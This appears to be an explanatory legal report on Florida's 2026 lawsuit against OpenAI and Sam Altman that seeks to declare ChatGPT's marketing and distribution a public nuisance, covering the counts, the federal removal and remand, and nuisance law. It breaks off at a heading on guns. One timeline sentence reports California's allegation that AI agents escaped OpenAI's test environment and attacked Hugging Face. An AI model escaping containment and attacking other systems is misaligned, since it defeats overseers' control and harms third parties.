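# Florida's public nuisance case against OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT

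## What has Florida asked the court to declare?

In a lawsuit filed on June 1, 2026, Florida asked a state court to declare that the way OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, market and distribute the chatbot ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety, which the state can sue to stop. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, a news item from the week of the filing, called this an unusual approach that could set a precedent for chatbots. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought the case in the circuit court for Highlands County. He accuses the defendants of promoting ChatGPT as safe and reliable when they knew it was neither, and he also wants money and changes to the product.

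### The parties

The plaintiff is the attorney general's office, not Uthmeier himself. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed him to lead the office in February 2025, and Uthmeier won a full term in November 2026, according to CBS News' *James Uthmeier wins Florida attorney general race, defeating Jose Javier Rodriguez*.

Florida is suing Altman and five connected organisations, which it refers to collectively as "OpenAI". The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) describes each organisation's role. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit parent that governs the others. OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose), builds and markets the products. OpenAI OpCo runs ChatGPT and its subscriptions, OpenAI Global is OpCo's direct parent, and OpenAI Holdings owns the intellectual property. Florida alleges that Altman, who lives in California,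 personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and it wants to hold him liable in his own right.

The signature pages list three lawyers from the private firm Keller Postman alongside the attorney general's own. Ashley Keller is in the firm's office in Coral Gables, Florida. The other two are in Chicago and still needed the court's permission to appear in a Florida case.

### What kind of document this is

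A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. It contains the plaintiff's account of what the defendants did and which legal rules they broke. Each legal claim is called a count, and a plaintiff can win on one count and lose on another, even if both rest on the same facts. The complaint ends with the "prayer for relief", an old name for the list of what the plaintiff wants from the court.

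The complaint contains allegations, not findings. Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It pleads everything else "upon information and belief", meaning that it has reason to think the claims are true but has not witnessed the events. Much of the factual section draws on press reports, published studies and other people's lawsuits. The account of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, cites the complaint in an earlier California case against OpenAI. The passage on the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU) draws on a complaint by a victim's widow. Both passages therefore rely on allegations that were themselves unproven, although state prosecutors had already read the chat logs in the FSU case.

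OpenAI publicly responded to the suit by saying it had put protections in place, especially for minors. It pointed to parental controls and age-detection tools, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Florida sues OpenAI, claiming it's downplaying safety issues*. Florida had already alleged that the parental controls, which date from September 2025, work only if a family chooses to link the child's account to a parent's, and that even then parents receive alerts only in limited situations.

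### The ten counts

Four of the ten counts are based on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. One of the four uses the standard in the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a federal law that requires companies to notify parents and get their consent before collecting data from children under 13. Two more counts are based on strict product liability, under which a maker is responsible for harm from a defective product without proof that the maker was careless.

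| Count | Legal basis | What Florida alleges | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | FDUTPA: unfair practices | The defendants offered a dangerous product without adequate testing, warnings or age checks | All six |
| II | FDUTPA: unconscionable practices | They gave users, children included, take-it-or-leave-it terms for an unsafe product | All six |
| III | FDUTPA: deceptive practices | They told the public that ChatGPT was safe, capable and properly tested while knowing otherwise | All six |
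| IV | FDUTPA: unfair practices, measured by COPPA | They collected data from children under 13 without notice to parents or parental consent | All six |
| V | Negligence | They failed to take reasonable care in designing ChatGPT, testing it and warning of its risks | All six |
| VI | Gross negligence | They consciously disregarded a great danger, for example by rushing out the GPT-4o model in 2024 | All six |
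| VII | Strict product liability: design defect | ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, its risks outweigh its benefits, and safer designs were feasible | All six |
| VIII | Strict product liability: failure to warn | They gave no adequate warning about self-harm, violence, cognitive decline or addiction | All six |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe for teenagers when it knew, or should have known, that it was not | The five OpenAI entities |
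| X | Public nuisance | The defendants' conduct harms public health, safety and peace across Florida | All six |

Counts I and II list the same ten practices almost word for word but apply different legal tests. By Florida's account of the law, a practice is unfair (Count I) if it offends established public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or substantially harmful to consumers. It is unconscionable (Count II) if the consumer had no meaningful choice and the terms also unreasonably favoured the other side. The state could therefore prove every fact in Count II and still lose that count if the court decided that people who dislike ChatGPT's terms can use something else. To prove deception under Count III, the state has to show a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment.

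Count IV has had the most practical effect so far. Florida says it is making no federal claim and cites COPPA only as a standard for what is unfair under state law. OpenAI still relied on this count to move the case to federal court, where it stayed until September.

In Count III, Florida accuses Altman of deceptive practices under the consumer statute, but it brings the common-law fraud claim in Count IX only against the companies.

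### The finding about a public nuisance

In Count X, the last count, Florida alleges that the defendants created a public nuisance through the conduct described in Counts I to IX. It also alleges that this conduct was unreasonable in any case, because they offered ChatGPT without due care and without warning of risks they knew about. Florida bases the count on sections 60.05 and 823.01 of the Florida Statutes and on the common law, the rules judges have developed through past decisions. It is an open question whether those rules apply to a chatbot.

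On the public nuisance count, Florida asks the court to find that the defendants' "marketing, promotion, sale, and distribution of ChatGPT in Florida constitutes a public nuisance" (prayer for relief, item B).

Nobody has asked the court to declare that Altman himself is a public nuisance. Press accounts have often lost detail in shortening Florida's request. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, published on August 21, 2026, says Florida wants both classified "as a 'public nuisance'", which is wrong about Altman. He is a defendant to Count X, so a court could hold him responsible for the nuisance, much as it could hold a factory owner responsible for smoke.

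Item B concerns what the defendants do with ChatGPT in Florida, and it covers sale and distribution, not only advertising. The headline is therefore imprecise about ChatGPT, though it has some basis, because elsewhere in Count X the state blames the product's "design and function". A finding about the defendants' conduct would leave open the possibility that the same chatbot, sold with age checks and honest warnings, would not be a nuisance.

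Florida's request for the declaration has been in the complaint since June 1, and The Decoder mentioned it in a headline that week. The new development Tom's Hardware reported in August was that the case had been in federal court for seven weeks without a ruling on whether it belonged there.

The whole prayer runs from A to J:

- A: judgment for the state under FDUTPA and the two nuisance statutes.
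- B: the finding that marketing, promoting, selling and distributing ChatGPT in Florida is a public nuisance.
- C: a finding that the defendants breached their duty of care to Florida consumers.
- D: a permanent injunction against the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance statutes.
- E: a permanent injunction against collecting data from children under 13 without notice to parents, verifiable parental consent, a way for parents to review the data, and limits on what OpenAI gathers and how it protects it.
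- F: a permanent injunction against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them.
- G: civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation of FDUTPA.
- H: damages, including treble damages (three times the loss) and punitive damages (an extra sum meant as punishment).
- I: lawyers' fees and the costs of the investigation.
- J: anything else the court thinks appropriate.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys can face punishment for contempt of court. A court issues a permanent injunction after the plaintiff has won the case. A temporary injunction keeps the situation from changing while the case is pending, and Florida asked for one separately in September.

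A civil penalty is money a defendant pays the government for breaking a statute, while damages compensate for a loss. Under FDUTPA, a violation is willful if the defendant knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive, which is a lower bar than the everyday meaning of "willful". The prayer for relief does not state a total penalty. Uthmeier has threatened penalties in the billions, according to The Decoder, and reaching one billion dollars at the maximum rate would require 100,000 violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, so the total would depend heavily on what the court counted as a single violation.

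The ten items do not include an express request to take ChatGPT off the market in Florida. At his June 1 press conference, Uthmeier spoke of making the company pay and of "changing the program" to add parental controls, according to WGCU's *Florida Attorney General Uthmeier says state files suit against OpenAI* (2026). The list also does not include the word "abate", which means to end a nuisance or pay to repair its effects. Florida asks for abatement in Count X, where it seeks both money and an injunction for that purpose.

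### The separate criminal investigation

On April 21, six weeks before the lawsuit, Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI. The investigation is separate from the civil suit, though news stories often mention them together. In a civil suit, the plaintiff usually has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, and a defendant who loses has to pay money or obey a court order. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. During an investigation, prosecutors gather evidence to decide whether to charge anyone.

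Florida's criminal investigation concerns the FSU shooting, which killed two people. The Office of Statewide Prosecution opened it after reviewing conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the attack. The legal theory, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), is that Florida law treats anyone who "aids, abets, or counsels" a crime as just as responsible as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said in the same release that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder." When he announced the investigation, he had not yet decided whether OpenAI could bear criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's answers, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

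Prosecutors began by subpoenaing OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on cooperation with the police. They also asked for organisation charts and staff lists for three dates, the last of which was the day of the shooting. In response, OpenAI told Engadget that "ChatGPT is not responsible for this terrible crime", a statement Engadget repeated in *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

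The civil complaint uses some of the same language, saying early on that ChatGPT "aided and abetted" mass shooters. But none of its ten counts charges a crime, and a finding of public nuisance would not make OpenAI or Altman guilty of one. The civil case is also much broader, with the FSU shooting as one of many episodes. On June 1 the attorney general's office described the criminal investigation as ongoing. At the end of September, FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* still referred only to "possible criminal charges".

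### Timeline

- April 9, 2026: Uthmeier announces a first investigation of OpenAI in a post on X, as reported by Fabbro (2026), in *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*.
- April 21: he announces the criminal investigation.
- June 1: Florida files the civil complaint in Highlands County, with the nuisance request in it.
- July 2: OpenAI moves the case to federal court. Florida asks on July 10 to have it back.
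- Early September: the federal court returns the case to the state court, a ruling that Mealey's, in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), reported on September 10.
- September 28: Florida asks for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, restrict the development of new models, according to Perry (2026), in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*.
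- October 14: eight other state attorneys general sue OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, as Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.
- November: Florida's injunction request is still waiting for a decision, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT, and its public nuisance count concerns a consumer product and the people who use it. California also alleged a public nuisance when it sued OpenAI on November 16, but over quite different conduct. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges that AI agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July and attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

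## Why did OpenAI want a federal court, and why did it lose?

OpenAI moved the case to federal court on the basis of Count IV alone, arguing that a count based on COPPA made the whole case federal. In early September, Judge Aileen Cannon ruled that she had no jurisdiction, or legal power to hear the case, and sent it back to Highlands County.

Florida said OpenAI moved the case to federal court to delay it. Other reasons are plausible, and the most important for the public nuisance count is that a federal judge would probably have been more cautious than a state judge about extending Florida law to a chatbot.

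### How a case gets into federal court

In a removal, a defendant moves a case from state court to federal court. It doesn't need permission from the plaintiff or either court. It files a notice in the federal court that covers the area, explaining why that court has jurisdiction, and gives a copy to the state court, which must then stop work on the case. All the defendants who have received the lawsuit must agree to the move, and the notice is due within 30 days of formal delivery of the complaint. OpenAI filed its notice 31 days after Florida sued, so it probably used most of the time it had.

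A federal judge examines the defendant's reasons only after the case has moved, usually because the plaintiff asks for a remand, an order sending the case back to state court. The defendant must then prove that the case belongs in federal court. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, also requires federal judges in those states to resolve doubts in favour of remand.

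Most private lawsuits reach federal court in one of two ways. Diversity jurisdiction covers disputes over more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. Federal-question jurisdiction covers claims that arise under federal law.

Florida's suit does not qualify for diversity jurisdiction, which covers disputes between citizens of different states, because a state is not a "citizen" of any state, itself included. That is true even though none of the defendants is from Florida. The Florida Attorney General's Office describes them as five Delaware entities based in San Francisco and a chief executive who lives in California. A 2005 law relaxed the diversity rules for large class actions and similar mass lawsuits, but it doesn't help OpenAI, because the Supreme Court held in Mississippi v. AU Optronics (2014) that a suit with a state as its only plaintiff is not a "mass action" under that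 law.

OpenAI has had trouble establishing diversity even against a private plaintiff. A Georgia radio host sued the company for defamation over a false ChatGPT answer, and OpenAI removed the case to federal court. For diversity purposes, a limited liability company like the defendant, OpenAI LLC, is a citizen of every state where one of its owners is a citizen. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Defamation Suit Gets Sent Back to Georgia State Court* (2023) reports that the company declined to reveal more about its owners and gave up trying to stay in federal court.

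OpenAI therefore needed a federal question to remove Florida's case, and that question generally has to be in the plaintiff's own claims. A federal defence doesn't count, however strong. OpenAI may well argue that the First Amendment protects ChatGPT's answers, or that Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others, blocks some of Florida's claims. Neither argument could have justified removal, since state judges can decide federal defences themselves.

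One federal claim is enough, though, because a federal court with jurisdiction over it can usually also hear state-law claims that arise from the same events. If OpenAI had been right about Count IV, the public nuisance count could have moved to federal court too.

### The count about children's data

COPPA applies to websites and online services directed at children under 13, and to any operator with "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules. Operators must notify parents, get their consent, and let them refuse further use of the information. Operators also may not make a child provide more data than an activity reasonably requires.

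Florida alleges that ChatGPT has tens of thousands of users under 13 in the state and that the defendants know children of that age use it. A child can get an account by entering a false date of birth. According to the complaint, OpenAI also collects data from conversations with people who have no account and have never seen its terms. Once a child has an account, ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details for use in later conversations. Florida lists age, location, health information, and audio and video recordings among the data collected.

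The allegation about what the defendants know could be hard to prove. Knowing that some children use a service is different from knowing that a particular user is a child. A court would have to decide how much knowledge COPPA requires, unless Florida could show that ChatGPT was directed at children.

Florida could have made these accusations in a federal COPPA case. 15 U.S.C. § 6504 lets a state attorney general sue in federal district court on behalf of the state's residents, normally after notifying the FTC. Florida instead brought them under its own consumer statute, FDUTPA, which treats a breach of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a violation of FDUTPA itself. The right to sue and the penalties therefore come from Florida law.

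Florida disclaimed any federal claim twice, in paragraph 30 of the complaint and in paragraph 234, inside Count IV, where it added that it was not using its authority to enforce COPPA. These disclaimers help Florida but don't settle the matter, because a federal judge has to ask what Florida would need to prove. To prove Count IV as written, Florida would have to show that the defendants broke COPPA.

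### A state claim with a federal question inside it

OpenAI told the federal court that Florida was explicitly bringing claims under federal law because it alleged COPPA violations, according to ABC Color's *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026). After Florida asked for a remand, OpenAI added that applying COPPA to what it called "artificial intelligence research services" raised a novel question, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI also argued that Congress, in section 6504, had allowed states to enforce COPPA only in federal court.

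The argument about novelty depends on a small exception to the usual rule. A claim created by state law normally belongs in state court, but a few such claims depend so heavily on federal law that a federal court can take them. The Supreme Court set out the test in Grable & Sons v. Darue (2005) and restated it in Gunn v. Minton (2013). The federal issue must be:

1. necessarily raised by the state claim
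2. actually disputed
3. substantial, meaning important to the federal system as a whole
4. suitable for a federal court to decide without upsetting the division of work between federal and state courts that Congress approved.

A defendant has to satisfy all four requirements.

OpenAI had a good argument that Count IV necessarily raised a federal issue, because Florida had put its COPPA allegations in a separate count that would have very little left without them. Florida answered, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, that COPPA was only one of several theories supporting its claims under the state's consumer statute, FDUTPA. The state pointed to its other accusations about warnings, testing, reliability and OpenAI's descriptions of ChatGPT. Under Supreme Court precedent, a claim does not necessarily raise a federal issue if the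 plaintiff could win it on a theory that involves no federal law. Much therefore depends on whether the court treats Count IV as a separate claim or treats the four FDUTPA counts as versions of one claim. Florida also wrote in Count IV that protecting young children's data was an established public policy of the state, which gave it a possible but weak way to win the count without COPPA.

OpenAI probably had little difficulty meeting the requirement of an actual dispute. Florida said the company had broken COPPA, and OpenAI argued that the statute's application to its services was unsettled.

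It was much harder for OpenAI to show that the federal issue was substantial. The Supreme Court requires the issue to matter to the federal system as a whole, so its importance to Florida and OpenAI was not enough. In Grable, the Internal Revenue Service had seized a company's land and sold it to pay a tax debt. The company sued the buyer in state court, arguing that the agency had not notified it properly. The whole case depended on the meaning of a federal tax law, and the issue was substantial because the answer would affect the government's ability to collect taxes by selling property. In Gunn, an inventor sued his former lawyers for failing to raise an argument in a patent case. The state court would have had to decide whether that argument would have worked, but its answer would have had little effect on patent law outside the dispute, so the Supreme Court left the case with the state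 courts.

Count IV has something in common with each case. Many companies and parents would like to know what counts as an AI company "knowing" that it is talking to a child, and conflicting answers from 50 states would be awkward. OpenAI could reasonably say that this was a bigger issue than a lawyer's mistake in one patent case. But a legal question isn't substantial just because it is new. Florida was not challenging anything a federal agency had done, and most of Count IV depends on facts about one company: what it collected, what notice it gave and what it knew about its users.

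An Eleventh Circuit decision that binds federal judges in Florida supports the same conclusion. In Adventure Outdoors v. Bloomberg (2008), a Georgia gun shop sued New York's mayor and other city officials for defamation because they had accused it of breaking federal gun laws. To decide whether the accusation was true, the court would have to consider whether the shop had broken federal law. The Eleventh Circuit still sent the case back to state court, partly because the dispute was mainly about what had happened in the shop.

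OpenAI's other serious problem was the division of work between state and federal courts. Florida's legislature wrote FDUTPA to follow federal consumer protection policy, and judges applying it must give great weight to how the FTC and federal courts interpret unfairness. If every borrowed federal standard created a federal case, a large share of Florida's consumer protection cases could move to federal court.

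The Supreme Court worried about this kind of shift in Merrell Dow v. Thompson (1986). Families there sued a drug company under state law and used a breach of federal drug-labelling rules as evidence of negligence. The Court refused to treat the claim as federal, largely because Congress had given private people no right to sue under those rules. OpenAI's position is better than the drug company's because Congress did give states a right to sue under COPPA and named federal court as the place to do it. But that right does not by itself prevent states from using their own consumer laws.

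### The complete preemption argument

OpenAI's point about section 6504 leads to a separate doctrine called complete preemption, under which a few federal laws displace state law so fully that courts treat a state-law claim as a federal one. The doctrine is an exception to the principle that plaintiffs can choose which law to sue under. If it had applied, Count IV would have been a federal claim despite Florida's disclaimers.

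The Supreme Court has recognised complete preemption under only a few federal statutes. They include the laws on collective bargaining agreements, on employee benefit plans, and on the interest national banks may charge. In Beneficial National Bank v. Anderson (2003), the Court asked whether Congress meant the federal law to provide the only claim for the wrong in question.

That intention is hard to find in COPPA. Section 6504 covers suits to enforce the federal rules, and it says a state "may" bring them in federal court. OpenAI could be right that a state must bring a COPPA claim in federal court and still lose, because Florida said it was not bringing one.

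Section 6502(d) of COPPA also weakens the argument for complete preemption. It bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with the federal treatment of the same conduct, which suggests that consistent state rules can survive. In Jones v. Google (2022), a case about tracking children on YouTube, the federal appeals court for the western states held that COPPA did not block state-law claims based on conduct that COPPA also prohibits. That decision doesn't bind Florida's courts, but its reasoning fits Count IV closely.

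Jones concerned ordinary preemption, a defence in which a company argues that federal law overrides the state claim. A state judge can decide whether it does. Although OpenAI failed to show complete preemption, it can still raise this defence in Highlands County. It could argue that Florida is demanding more than COPPA does, or that FDUTPA's civil penalties are inconsistent with the federal scheme.

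### Florida's reply and its request for fees

Florida asked for a remand on July 10, eight days after the removal. WQCS reported that the state repeated the disclaimer from its complaint and added that it was seeking no remedy under COPPA. The state also called OpenAI's reasons for removal "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused the company of trying to delay the litigation, according to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026).

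Florida also wanted OpenAI to pay the costs and lawyers' fees that the removal had caused. A federal judge who remands a case can order this, but the Supreme Court held in Martin v. Franklin Capital (2005) that a defendant should normally pay only if it had no objectively reasonable basis for removal. Florida therefore had to show that OpenAI's argument was unreasonable, not just wrong.

The dispute over fees involved three earlier remand rulings, in New Mexico v. Meta, California v. TikTok and New Jersey v. Discord. In each case, a state had sued a technology company over risks to young users, and a federal court had sent the case back to state court. New Mexico later won a jury penalty and a nuisance order against Meta in its own courts. Rulings like these made OpenAI's chances look poor, but none was binding on a federal judge in Florida. The question about COPPA and AI services was also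 newer than the general argument for removal. "Preposterous" seems too strong for the argument under Grable, given how Florida had built Count IV, though it fits the complete preemption argument a little better.

OpenAI had already fought over fees in the Georgia defamation case. The federal judge there declined to make the company pay for its failed removal, but the Eleventh Circuit vacated that decision and returned the question to him, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Sends OpenAI Fee Fight Back To District Court*. The appeals court's ruling did not mean that OpenAI had to pay, but it showed that a company can win on fees before the trial judge and still have to defend that result on appeal.

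### Judge Cannon's decision

The two sides finished their written arguments on July 31, and Cannon ruled by September 10, when Mealey's reported the decision. She rejected both of OpenAI's arguments for federal jurisdiction, holding that the court lacked jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on a violation of federal law and that complete preemption did not apply. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported on September 14 that the remand covered the claims against both Altman and the company.

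Neither account identifies which of the four Grable requirements OpenAI failed to meet. It most likely failed on substantiality, the federal-state balance, or both, because those were the weakest parts of its case. The accounts also leave unclear whether Cannon granted Florida's request for fees.

OpenAI almost certainly cannot appeal the remand. Under section 1447(d) of title 28, an order sending a case back to state court for lack of jurisdiction "is not reviewable on appeal or otherwise", even if the judge made a mistake. Congress made exceptions for cases removed because they involve federal officers or certain civil rights, but OpenAI's COPPA argument fits neither exception. Either side can usually appeal a decision on fees, however, as the Georgia case shows.

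The remand decided only which court hears the case. Cannon did not rule that OpenAI had broken COPPA, that FDUTPA can borrow the federal standard in this way, or that ChatGPT is a public nuisance. The Supreme Court held in Kircher v. Putnam Funds Trust (2006) that a state court may reconsider a preemption question after an unappealable remand. OpenAI can therefore reuse some of its COPPA arguments as a defence to Count IV.

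OpenAI could try to remove the case a second time only if something important changed. If Florida added a direct claim under COPPA, for example, OpenAI would have another 30 days to try. Florida has not done that, but Perry reported that the injunction it requested in September would bar OpenAI from collecting data from children under 13 without written notice. That wording is close to COPPA's own.

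### What OpenAI stood to gain

OpenAI was trying to keep the lawsuit away from a state jury, as a Tom's Hardware headline said, but federal courts also have juries, and Florida had demanded one. Whether a jury would decide the nuisance count is a separate issue. Removal would have changed where the jurors came from. A state jury would come from Highlands County, which has about 100,000 residents, while a federal jury in Fort Pierce could come from five counties, including Highlands. That pool is larger but still local, and it doesn't look like a strong reason to risk a fight over jurisdiction.

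The choice between a state and a federal judge may have mattered more. Florida's circuit judges stand for election every six years, while federal judges serve for life. Companies from outside a state have long seen federal judges as less exposed to local pressure, and here the opponent was the state's own attorney general. The court assigned the case to Cannon at random, according to ABC Color. She ruled against OpenAI even though she was appointed in 2020 by President Trump, whose administration opposes heavy state regulation of AI.

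The choice of court could matter most for the public nuisance claim. A federal judge handling a state-law claim has to predict how the state's highest court would rule, and federal judges often refuse to extend state law into new areas. Florida's judges can develop Florida law themselves, and nobody has yet settled whether the state's nuisance rules cover a chatbot. An appeal from the state court in Highlands County goes to Florida's Sixth District Court of Appeal and possibly on to the Florida Supreme Court. A federal appeal would have gone to the Eleventh Circuit, which can ask the Florida Supreme Court to answer a question of state law but doesn't have to.

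In federal court, OpenAI could also have asked to move the case to California, where it is based and where many of its witnesses presumably work. A federal judge can transfer a case to another federal district for convenience, but a Florida state judge cannot transfer one to a court in another state.

Federal and Florida courts also test complaints differently, and the federal rules don't always favour OpenAI. A federal judge can dismiss a case if the complaint doesn't plead enough facts to make its claims plausible. Florida requires a statement of the "ultimate facts" behind each claim, but its judges generally accept those facts as true without asking how plausible they are. Much of the state's complaint rests on press reports and other people's lawsuits, so a plausibility test might have helped OpenAI. State court may be better for the company on punitive damages. A Florida statute requires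 plaintiffs to show some evidence before they can claim punitive damages, and the Eleventh Circuit has held that this rule doesn't apply to complaints in federal court. Florida asked for punitive damages in its original complaint, so OpenAI could now ask the state judge to strike that request.

Some older differences between Florida and federal courts have largely disappeared. Florida adopted the federal test for expert evidence in 2019 and the federal standard for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, in 2021. Either court would therefore apply broadly similar legal tests to disputes over whether ChatGPT caused particular deaths.

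The removal gained OpenAI about ten weeks, because the state court could not act until the remand. Florida could have asked Cannon for a temporary injunction in the meantime, but that would have been awkward while it was arguing that she had no jurisdiction. It filed its injunction request in Highlands County on September 28, less than three weeks after the first report of the remand. Ten weeks is short in a case that could last years, but the delay was of some use to a company facing demands to change its product. Florida's accusation doesn't prove that delay was OpenAI's motive.

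Even if OpenAI had won, the case might not have stayed in federal court. In Royal Canin v. Wullschleger (2025), the Supreme Court held that if a plaintiff drops every federal claim from its complaint after a case reaches federal court, the remaining state claims must go back to state court. Florida could have deleted Count IV, its most specific accusation about children's data, and asked for a remand on the other nine counts, including public nuisance.

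### The case in Highlands County since September

The case has had little visible activity apart from the injunction request. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) tracks the suit under its state case number, 26000295GCAXMX, and lists no event after September 28. It also omits the removal and the remand, so the lack of later entries is weak evidence that nothing happened. *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times in October, also mentions no step after the injunction request.

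As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a trial date in the state's case or of a motion to dismiss, which is a request to end a lawsuit because its claims fail even if the alleged facts are true. OpenAI has filed such motions in separate lawsuits by survivors of the Florida State University shooting and families of the victims. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on November 25 that the company had asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the amended versions of those suits, arguing that established law doesn't recognise the claims. A ruling there would not bind the judge in Highlands County, but both sides would probably cite it if it dealt with the same Florida law.

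## Can a chatbot be a public nuisance under Florida law?

No Florida appeals court has decided whether a chatbot can be a public nuisance. The state's nuisance statutes fit the case poorly because they mainly cover buildings and other places. Florida has a better chance under the common law, whose definition of a public nuisance is broad enough to cover ChatGPT, but many judges have refused to apply that definition to products that companies sell to the public.

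### The statutes

Count X cites sections 60.05 and 823.01 of the Florida Statutes, but it also depends on section 823.05, which it doesn't cite.

Section 823.01 of the Florida Statutes (2023), *Nuisances; penalty*, dates to 1832. It applies to any nuisance that bothers the community, harms public health or undermines morality, whether or not a building is involved. But it is a criminal statute that makes such nuisances misdemeanors and gives nobody a right to bring a civil suit. Florida judges also read criminal statutes narrowly when the wording is unclear.

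The attorney general's statutory right to sue comes from section 60.05, *Abatement of nuisances* (Florida Statutes, 2024), which dates from 1917 and applies to "any nuisance as defined in s. 823.05". Section 823.05, *Places and groups engaged in certain activities declared a nuisance* (Florida Statutes, 2023), begins with any "building, booth, tent, or place" that annoys the community or injures its health, then covers brothels, gambling houses and any place where people break state law.

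Florida would have to argue that a website or an app is a "place", as people imply when they talk about visiting one. But judges usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, and the words before "place" include "building", "booth" and "tent", which are all physical. In Gil v. Winn-Dixie (2021), the Eleventh Circuit held that a website was not a "place" of public accommodation under federal disability law. The court later withdrew that opinion because the dispute had ended, so it is not binding, but OpenAI can still use its reasoning.

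Other parts of section 60.05 also assume a physical property. Notices go to the owner's address on the tax roll, and the costs of a successful suit become a claim on the goods found in the place and then on the land. Florida's best reply from the text is that a notice has to describe the building only "if applicable", and that a criminal gang can be a nuisance under section 823.05 without any building at all. OpenAI could answer that legislators added gangs to the statute in 2008, which suggests that the older wording didn't cover them.

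A 1974 case gives Florida some help. A farmer in Ruskin protected a 40-acre strawberry field with gas-powered scarecrows that made a noise like a shotgun less than a minute apart, and the attorney general sued. According to the Florida District Court of Appeal (1974), the trial judge dismissed the suit, noting that section 60.05 covers nuisances "as defined in" section 823.05. The appeal court held that the attorney general could sue even though the statute didn't list the activity, according to LexPlug's case summary, *State ex rel. Shevin v. Morgan*. However, the decision doesn't loosen the requirement of a place, since the noise came from a field.

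Reading "place" to include a chatbot would also bring in every search engine and messaging app. Section 60.05 gives the same right to sue to every sheriff, city attorney and county attorney, and to "any citizen of the county", so any of them could sue over one of these services in the state's name. A judge is likely to hesitate before accepting such a broad reading.

The state also takes a financial risk by suing under section 60.05. If the defendant wins and the court finds there was "no reasonable ground" for the suit, the state must pay the defendant's costs and lawyers' fees. The argument from the strawberry case is probably good enough to avoid that.

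### The common-law definition

Florida also bases Count X on the common law, which avoids the problem of place. A related statute, *Abatement of nuisances; enforcement* (Florida Statutes, 2024), orders courts to abate the nuisances mentioned in section 823.05, but it doesn't say that no others exist. If Florida relied on the common law alone, it would lose the advantage of section 60.05, under which a judge who finds a nuisance "shall" issue a permanent injunction. At common law, the judge has more discretion.

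In Count X, the Florida Attorney General's Office defines a public nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Taken literally, that would cover a flu outbreak or a noisy parade. The office also alleges that the defendants' conduct violates common rights, subverts public order and causes damage to the public in general. That wording closely follows the Florida Supreme Court's in Orlando Sports Stadium v. State (1972), which upheld the nuisance statutes in a case about illegal drug use at a stadium's rock concerts. The case is useful to the state because the nuisance came from what the stadium's customers did.

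Lawyers elsewhere usually start from section 821B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American common law that the American Law Institute published in 1979. It isn't binding in Florida, but judges often rely on it. It uses the standard definition, an unreasonable interference with a public right, and lists three circumstances that can make an interference unreasonable:

- it significantly affects public health, safety, peace, comfort or convenience
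- a statute, ordinance or regulation forbids the conduct
- the conduct is continuing or has long-lasting effects, and the defendant knows or has reason to know that it significantly affects the public right.

A plaintiff must also show that the defendant caused the interference. Some courts add that the defendant must have controlled whatever caused the harm when the harm occurred. The Rhode Island Supreme Court set out this four-part test in 2008, and it is a good test for Count X because it includes control, the requirement that product makers most often rely on.

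### How nuisance law reached products

In medieval England, a public nuisance was a minor offence against the Crown, typically blocking a highway or encroaching on royal land. Officials later applied the idea to river pollution, smoke, stored explosives and disorderly houses. In each case the defendant was doing something, usually on land, that interfered with something the public shared, and a court could end the problem by ordering the defendant to stop.

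A product is different because its maker sells it and someone else uses it. In the 1990s, states suing cigarette companies included nuisance among their claims, but the cases settled, which left the theory largely untested. Cities and counties then tried the same theory against gun makers.

#### Guns

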